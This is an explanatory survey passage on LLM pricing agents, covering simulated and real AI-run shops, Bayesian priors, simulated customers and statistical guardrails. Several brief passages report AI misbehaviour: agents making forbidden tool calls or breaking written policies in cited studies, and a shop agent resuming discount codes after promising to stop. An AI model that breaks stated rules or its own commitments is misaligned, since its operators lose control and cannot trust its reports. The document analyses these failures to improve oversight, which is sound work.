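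Fan and colleagues note that an agent can't tell from sales alone how sensitive customers are to price, because four other hidden factors multiply the same sales figure. But the simulated sales have almost no random variation, and most of those factors barely change from one weekday to the next, so a store that charged different prices on Tuesday and Wednesday would learn a good deal. The models hardly ever produced this kind of evidence, so they had little to overgeneralize from, much like the banks that held one interest rate for years.

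#### Forgetting the best price already won

The models also had to learn about prices as buyers. Each honest supplier has a lowest price it will accept, which is fixed all year and hidden from the agent. A completed deal shows that this floor is no higher than the price the agent paid. Daily sales vary by chance, but the floor doesn't, so one low-priced purchase is enough to know that the supplier can go that low again.

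Sixteen of the 18 models tended to get worse deals as the year went on. When they bought the same item from the same supplier again, they overpaid, relative to the best price they had already won, by more than they would have if their own past prices had come in random order. The two exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, whose developer also built the benchmark.

Fan and colleagues can't say why. The program deletes old conversation to save space, and most models wrote little in the notebook that the program keeps, so the record of the earlier price may have been lost. Agents can therefore fail to learn because they lose good evidence, and not only because they rely on weak evidence.

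#### One bad review and forty price changes

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of online selling in which goods go straight from the supplier to the customer. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol priced its 50 opening products at 1.7 times cost or cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. A rule of thumb is a sensible start when there are no sales yet. In this simulator, ignoring fines and refunds, 1.7 times cost is the most profitable price if the price elasticity of demand is about 2.4. The best price is three times cost at an elasticity of 1.5, and only a third above cost at an elasticity of 4. Whether the formula did harm depends on how quickly the agent corrected its prices as sales came in.

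The clearest case of a large price change after a single event involved Qwen3.7-Max. An early bad review lowered its store's rating to three stars, and the agent repriced 40 listings to bring in more orders and repair the rating.

The agent probably overreacted, but the simulator gives its response some basis. A store's rating starts at 4.0, weighted as if it came from 20 earlier orders. If the first completed order gets a bad review, the rating drops to about 3.7, crossing a threshold that cuts demand for every product by a fifth. So one review did matter to the whole store. Three ordinary orders would have lifted the rating back over the threshold, although an order can take a week or more to complete.

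In one Claude Opus 4.8 run, the agent mistakenly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. It held this belief for most of the year, cutting its shop from 47 products to three between day 54 and day 322. Each product in this simulator draws its own customers, so every removal lost sales. As with the lessons Nakayashiki studied, the belief stayed in the agent's memory after the evidence for it was gone, and the shrinking shop left the agent with less and less data for discovering the mistake.

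Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 218,000 yuan in the same simulation, compared with 59,000 for the best combination of model and software. Their net profit margin was 35%, lower than that of most models, but they received several times as many orders. The models may have priced too high, but the difference could equally come from the choice of products, because the people switched much faster to whatever was selling that month.

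### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

Since April 2026, Andon Labs has let an agent called Luna run Andon Market, a small store in San Francisco that sells goods such as candles, games and books. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the store's products and sets their prices. People still do the physical work. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs employs the store's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

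Press coverage gives few figures. *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, a Particle.news summary, reports the founders' figures of about $15,000 spent on stock and about $2,000 in early sales. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the store was losing money by September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop with no customers.

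If the average purchase were $20, the early sales would amount to about 100 purchases, or two per product if the store stocks 50 products. As in the soda shop, the sales records also leave out visitors who bought nothing, but Luna has access to the store's cameras and could at least count visitors.

Luna, the store's agent, described its work in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the store's thirteenth day. Luna mentions pricing decisions in which cost data conflict with the store's market positioning and states that revenue is growing, but gives no example of such a decision and no sales figures. A language model's description of its own decisions is also weak evidence of how it made them.

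The post concedes that some early visitors came because they were curious about the AI. This is the same selection problem as in the gym and the office. A curious visitor may buy a candle as a souvenir at a price no neighbor would pay twice, so even accurate conclusions from the first weeks could be wrong by the summer. An attendant told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026) that the staff weren't pushing sales, which makes the early figures an even poorer guide to what the store could sell.

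Andon Market is one store run by one agent, and no other store on its street sells the same goods at different prices. If it fails, its accounts would look much the same whether the cause was its prices, choice of products, rent or location.

An agent called Mona runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, and some of its reported mistakes were unrelated to pricing. Willison (2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

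The café also makes too few sales to test prices quickly, a problem statistics can't solve. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. In the earlier comparison of $3.00 and $3.50, where about half of visitors bought, the seller needed about 8,100 visitors to find out which price earned more. At ten purchases a day, that test would take more than a year, even if the café sold only one product. Tuutti also reports that on many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's revenue.

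## Adding statistical checks to an LLM pricing agent

A shop with ten purchases a day can't gather evidence quickly, but it can keep its agent from drawing strong conclusions from a few sales. One way is to have the language model supply context, such as the usual price of soda or the news that a rival has opened next door, while a standard statistical routine estimates demand from the sales log. None of the pricing experiments described so far tested this design, though researchers have tested several of its parts.

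### The log, the estimate, the price and the notes

The routine needs a log with a row for every offer, including the ones visitors refused. Each row records the price, the time and whether the visitor bought. The log also marks the hours when the item was out of stock, because sales in those hours can understate demand. In AutoVend, by Shi and colleagues, recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock, and the agent can't see unmet demand.

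The log should also store the product description each visitor saw, because a language model can rewrite it at any time. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi et al., 2026) cites a field experiment in which a lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former clients. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. If an agent changes the description and the price on the same day, it can't tell which change affected sales.

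The routine uses this log to estimate the buying rate at each price, with a range around each estimate. A fixed rule then picks the next price, for example the one with the highest upper bound. The language model can propose prices for the list, but it doesn't do the arithmetic.

Software also writes the agent's notes, which replace the free-text "plans and insights" field that Bichler and colleagues describe. After four visitors, the note might read: "$3.00: 3 of 4 visitors bought. Estimate 50%, range 25% to 75%. No data at other prices." The counts matter because language models don't give a consistent weight to a rate stated without them. When Li and colleagues told models a rate without any observations behind it, the weight the models gave it depended on the wording of the next question. With one wording, new evidence did not change the models' estimate, and with another, they gave the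 rate as much weight as 54 observations.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) compared free-text notes with a calculated belief in a small experiment where GPT-4o played a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The player can give up one point to listen for a clue that is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door after one clue loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two matching clues gains 6.7.

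The agent that kept its own written notes opened a door on the first turn of every game, just like an agent with no notes, and each chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. A third agent, which received the exact probabilities from a separate program, listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40. The difference in correct choices could be due to chance, but the change in behavior is clear. In a second, more complicated game, the calculated probabilities did not clearly improve the score.

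### Three buyers out of four

Suppose the language model knows roughly how soda sells and guesses that 40% of visitors would buy at $3. The shop treats this guess as worth 10 visitors, as if it had already seen four buyers and six refusals. Three of the first four real visitors then buy. If w is the weight of the prior in visitors, m its buying rate, n the number of real visitors and s the number of buyers, the combined estimate is

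(w × m + s) / (w + n) = (10 × 0.4 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 7/14 = 50%

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the observed 75% toward the prior. The estimate is now based on the equivalent of seven buyers and seven refusals, and 95% of the probability lies between about 25% and 75%. The exact interval from the four visitors alone ran from 19% to 99%. The new range is narrower only because the prior adds information, so its reliability depends on the prior.

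To choose a price, the routine also has to assume how many customers would buy at other prices. Suppose it assumes that everybody would take a free can and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Both of the soda shop's demand curves fit this assumption. If a share r of customers buys at $3, the best price on that line is $1.50/(1 − r).

| Basis for the estimate | Buying rate at $3 | Best price |
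|---|---|---|
| Language model's prior alone | 40% | $2.50 |
| Prior and four visitors | 50% | $3.00 |
| Four visitors alone | 75% | $6.00 |

The combined estimate justifies staying at $3.00. An agent that took the 75% at face value would double its price to $6.00. The shop would then sell nothing if the steep curve is true. If the flat curve is true, it would earn $2.00 a visitor, the same as at $3.00.

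The range still allows best prices from $2.00 to $6.00, so the shop shouldn't settle permanently on $3.00. It also needs to try other prices to test the straight-line assumption, which it could do by showing some visitors $2.50 and others $3.50. If the 50% estimate is right, this test costs about 4 cents per visitor, which is worth paying unless the shop expects very few customers.

### How much weight the prior deserves

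The prior outweighs the shop's data until the number of visitors passes w, so the choice of 10 matters a great deal. The shop can base it on the language model's track record. It asks the model to guess the buying rates of products with long sales histories, without showing it those histories, and measures how far the guesses miss. If guesses near 40% typically miss by e, the matching weight is

w = 0.4 × 0.6 / e² − 1

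A typical miss of 15 percentage points gives a weight of about 10 visitors, compared with 95 for a miss of 5 points and 5 for a miss of 20 points.

A modest weight limits the harm from a bad prior. Suppose the flat curve is true, so two thirds of visitors buy at $3 and the prior is 27 points too low. With a weight of 10, the combined estimate is still more accurate on average than the raw buying rate through the first eight visitors. After that it is less accurate, but its typical error is always less than one point above the raw rate's. With a weight of 100, the typical error after 40 visitors would be 19 points, compared with 7 for the raw rate.

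The model's own confidence is a poor guide to how much weight its guess should get. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to guess how strongly various features affect an outcome such as a home's sale price, with a range for each guess. Depending on the problem, the 95% ranges contained from 10% to 100% of the true values. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer, because the answers shared the same errors. A developer who asked the pricing model 20 times and counted every answer as 10 visitors would give one guess the weight of 200 visitors. After 30 of 40 visitors bought, the shop's estimate would still be only 46%.

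Their results also suggest that a good prior becomes less useful as data accumulates. One data set covered 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the model to have memorized. With 20 sales to learn from, starting from the model's guesses cut the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and was gone by 100. On 18 other problems with 20 observations each, the guesses lowered the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six, made little difference on eight, and raised it by 8.8% to 57% on four. These tests involved predictions from several features, not willingness to pay, so the sample sizes won't carry over exactly.

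A shop with many products can also base its prior on sales of similar products. Shi and colleagues estimated each product's popularity for their simulator by moving its sales rate toward the average of its subcategory. A shop could similarly estimate a new soda's buying rate from its other drinks, and use the language model only for products unlike anything it has sold.

### Noticing a wrong prior

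A prior predicts what customers will do, so the shop can compare it with what happens. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes a standard method of generating artificial data from the prior and seeing how unusual the real data look beside them. If the soda shop's prior is right, there is a 22% chance that at least three of four visitors will buy, so the first four visitors are no reason to doubt it. The chance that at least 30 of 40 will buy is only 2.4%, and after a result like that the shop should give the prior less weight.

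If the prior were correct, four out of four visitors would still buy 5% of the time, so a handful of visitors is rarely enough to reveal a wrong prior. A conflict between the prior and the data also doesn't show which is wrong. The prior may be sound and the first 40 visitors unrepresentative, for example because they all came from the gym next door.

If the shop is unsure whether to trust the language model's prior, it can give half the weight to that prior and half to one that treats every buying rate as equally likely, then update the weights with Bayes' rule. After three of four visitors buy, the model's prior has 46% of the weight and the estimated buying rate is 59%. After 30 of 40 buy, its weight is 25% and the estimate is 72%, compared with 68% under the model's prior alone. This mixture corrects a bad prior faster, but it also gives four visitors more influence, since an estimate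 of 59% would justify a price of about $3.66.

Zou and Liu compared a mixture of this kind with a gate that accepts or rejects the model's guesses outright based on how close they are to the data. On one air-quality problem, the gate accepted harmful guesses every time. In the worst of 40 comparisons, the gate's extra error was 13.9% and the mixture's was 7.5%.

### Language models as simulated customers

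Some researchers use a language model to supply the whole demand curve by simulating the customers. Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, built such a simulator from online sales of trousers at the clothing chain H&M:

1. Sort past customers into types by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favorite category, and keep the 50 largest types.
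2. For each type, give GPT-5-mini a product's description, photo and possible prices, and ask how likely that customer is to buy at each price.
3. Use past sales to estimate how common each type is, how many shoppers never buy, and how far to correct the model's probabilities.

In one example, GPT-5-mini estimated a 64% chance that a frequent trousers buyer would buy a particular pair of jeans at $19.99. Huang and Wang fitted the simulator to 60 products and predicted daily sales of 40 others. The corrected simulator had a forecast error score of 0.94, compared with 1.00 for the uncorrected one (lower is better). A conventional model that used numerical summaries of the same text and photos scored 0.99, so the language model did better only after the correction, by about 5%.

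Those forecasts concern real purchases, but no real customer saw a price that the simulator chose. For the pricing test, Huang and Wang fitted the simulator to H&M sales and treated the result as the true market. They then drew artificial sales from it and fitted a new simulator to those. About 73 observations across 25 products were enough to choose prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue on other products. The market and the seller both used GPT-5-mini to represent customers, so the test can't reveal whether it represents them wrongly. The H&M records also contain only ordinary price changes, the kind of data that misled the grocery retailer in the experiment by Bray and colleagues.

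In Barro and colleagues' system, the language model writes the advertisement, while a separate demand model estimates the chance of a sale at each price. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimated revenue and sometimes tries a random one. Both models learn from every sale and refusal. In tests without real customers, training the ad writer raised revenue by 5.7%, 5.2% and 56% under three invented demand formulas, and by 5.8% in a simulator built from marketplace listings. The 56% gain came entirely from ads that more often included a feature the formula rewarded. Both sides of each comparison used the same pricing, so these gains reflect better advertising.

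*AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that sets daily discounts for new products on Alibaba's Tao Factory marketplace and was tested with real customers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a product's sales record, description and reviews, along with a forecast of how sales respond to price, and then chooses a change in the discount within limits set by business rules. A separate statistical estimator, trained on more than five million past pricing decisions, scored possible discounts, and Ma and colleagues trained the language model to prefer the ones with higher scores.

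The experiment randomly assigned about 200,000 products to several pricing systems and ran for over 60 days. The table shows results 14 days after a product's launch, relative to a neural network that predicts sales from price. The last column compares the share of products that met both their sales and return-on-investment targets.

| Pricing system | Sales value | Return on investment | Products reaching their targets |
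|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | +4.9% | +4.3% | −3.0% |
| Untrained 235-billion-parameter model | +10.5% | +6.6% | +7.4% |
| AIGP | +13.2% | +7.6% | +8.2% |

A large untrained model achieved most of the gain, and a much smaller one did better after training. The language model seems to help most where sales data are scarce. In an offline test, the estimator alone ranked an expert's discount above an altered one 97.5% of the time overall, but only 89.3% of the time for products with little history. For those products, AIGP did so 94.6% of the time. Matching experts doesn't show that the system has learned customers' limits, though. The live test may also overstate the gain, because Ma and colleagues randomized products rather than customers, so a discount on one product could have drawn buyers away from a similar product in another group.

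### Letting the model override the routine

In AIGP the language model reads a statistical forecast and makes the final choice, while the soda shop's design reverses the order and feeds the model's guess into the routine. The clearest comparison of the two arrangements comes from stock ordering. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,320 ordering problems, each of which began with only five past demand figures. The table gives the average scores with Gemini 3 Flash. Higher is better, and the margin of error is just under 0.02.

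| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Formula, using the language model's estimates | 0.501 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.538 |

The model did best when it could override the formula. It detected sudden changes in demand and used background knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear is seasonal, and the formula could do neither. But it sometimes mistook random variation for a change in demand, which is the error a pricing agent most needs to avoid. The agents in this test also received demand data even when stock ran out, whereas a shop that posts a price never sees how much more its buyers would have paid.

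A shop could allow overrides based on facts outside the sales log. If an override is based on a new rival opening or a heat wave starting, the routine can give older sales less weight and widen its range. An override based only on the last three visitors having bought adds no information, because the routine has already counted those sales.

### Instructions and enforced checks

A developer could instead tell the model to allow for small samples. Studies in other fields suggest that instructions help but leave many errors. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in more than 98% of test cases when its prompt left out the rules, and in 13% to 15% when the prompt included them. A separately trained checking model cut the rate to about 8%. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding general rules to the prompt cut violations from 95% to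 41% of risky cases. Many violations remained, partly because the prompt didn't include the facts needed to apply the rules. A pricing agent would be in the same position if it were told to be careful with small samples but not given a count of refusals.

Checks in ordinary software can do better when a rule depends on recorded facts. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested language models that plan responses to security incidents. Models from different providers broke the same written rules at different rates. A fixed program that checked each plan brought all the rates close to zero. Every violation it caught involved an action that needed approval, and a program can easily recognize such actions.

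A program can enforce some pricing rules just as easily. It can refuse any price below the product's cost, which would have stopped Anthropic's shop from selling metal cubes at a loss. It can also refuse discount codes, which the shop's agent was offering again within days of promising to stop. "Don't overgeneralize" is too vague for a program to check, but a program can check that the estimate comes from the routine and that the numbers in a note match the log.

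Checks can also block good decisions. The trained checker in *AgentPolicyForge* still rejected 6% to 7% of legitimate requests. If the flat curve is true and $4.50 is the best price, the soda shop could never discover this with its price capped at $3.50. Limiting how far the price can move in one step would instead let the shop reach $4.50 gradually.

### A test of an agent's discipline

A developer can find out whether an agent allows for sample size by showing it the same buying rate from different numbers of visitors. Asking about the principle isn't enough, since GPT-4 got the question about the two hospitals right in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023). The test could follow *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which showed seven open-weight models up to 100 coin flips, one at a time, and compared each model's estimate with the exact Bayesian answer.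 The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. All seven are older models, and none had to set a price.

For a pricing agent, the prompt would include the prior from the earlier example, a 40% buying rate at $3 with the weight of 10 visitors, and the straight line that relates buying rates to prices. In each session, the agent would receive one sales record and give an estimated buying rate, a 95% range and a price.

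| Visitors | 75% bought: correct estimate and range | Correct price | 25% bought: correct estimate | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% (25%–75%) | $3.00 | 36% | $2.33 |
| 40 | 68% (55%–80%) | $4.69 | 28% | $2.08 |
| 400 | 74% (70%–78%) | $5.80 | 25% | $2.01 |

An agent that ignores sample size would give the same price and a similar range in every row. The records in which 25% bought are included to catch agents that raise their price whenever the log contains more sales. Such an agent would appear to account for sample size when 75% bought, but it would also raise its price when 25% bought, when it should lower it.

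The agent's stated range may not reflect how much new data would change its estimate. To check, the researchers would add the same 16 new visitors, four of whom bought, to each record. Where 75% of the original visitors had bought, the estimate should then drop by 13 percentage points for a record of 4 visitors, 10 for a record of 40 and 2 for a record of 400. An agent could report a wide range after four visitors and still not change its estimate when given the new data.

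The same records could also be used to test which remedy works. One group of sessions would get only the sales record, and a second would also get an instruction to allow for small samples. A third would get the routine's estimate and range. A fourth would get the same estimate and range, and the software would reject any price outside the limits that the range supports. Comparing the second group with the last two would show how much the calculation and the enforced limits add to a written instruction.
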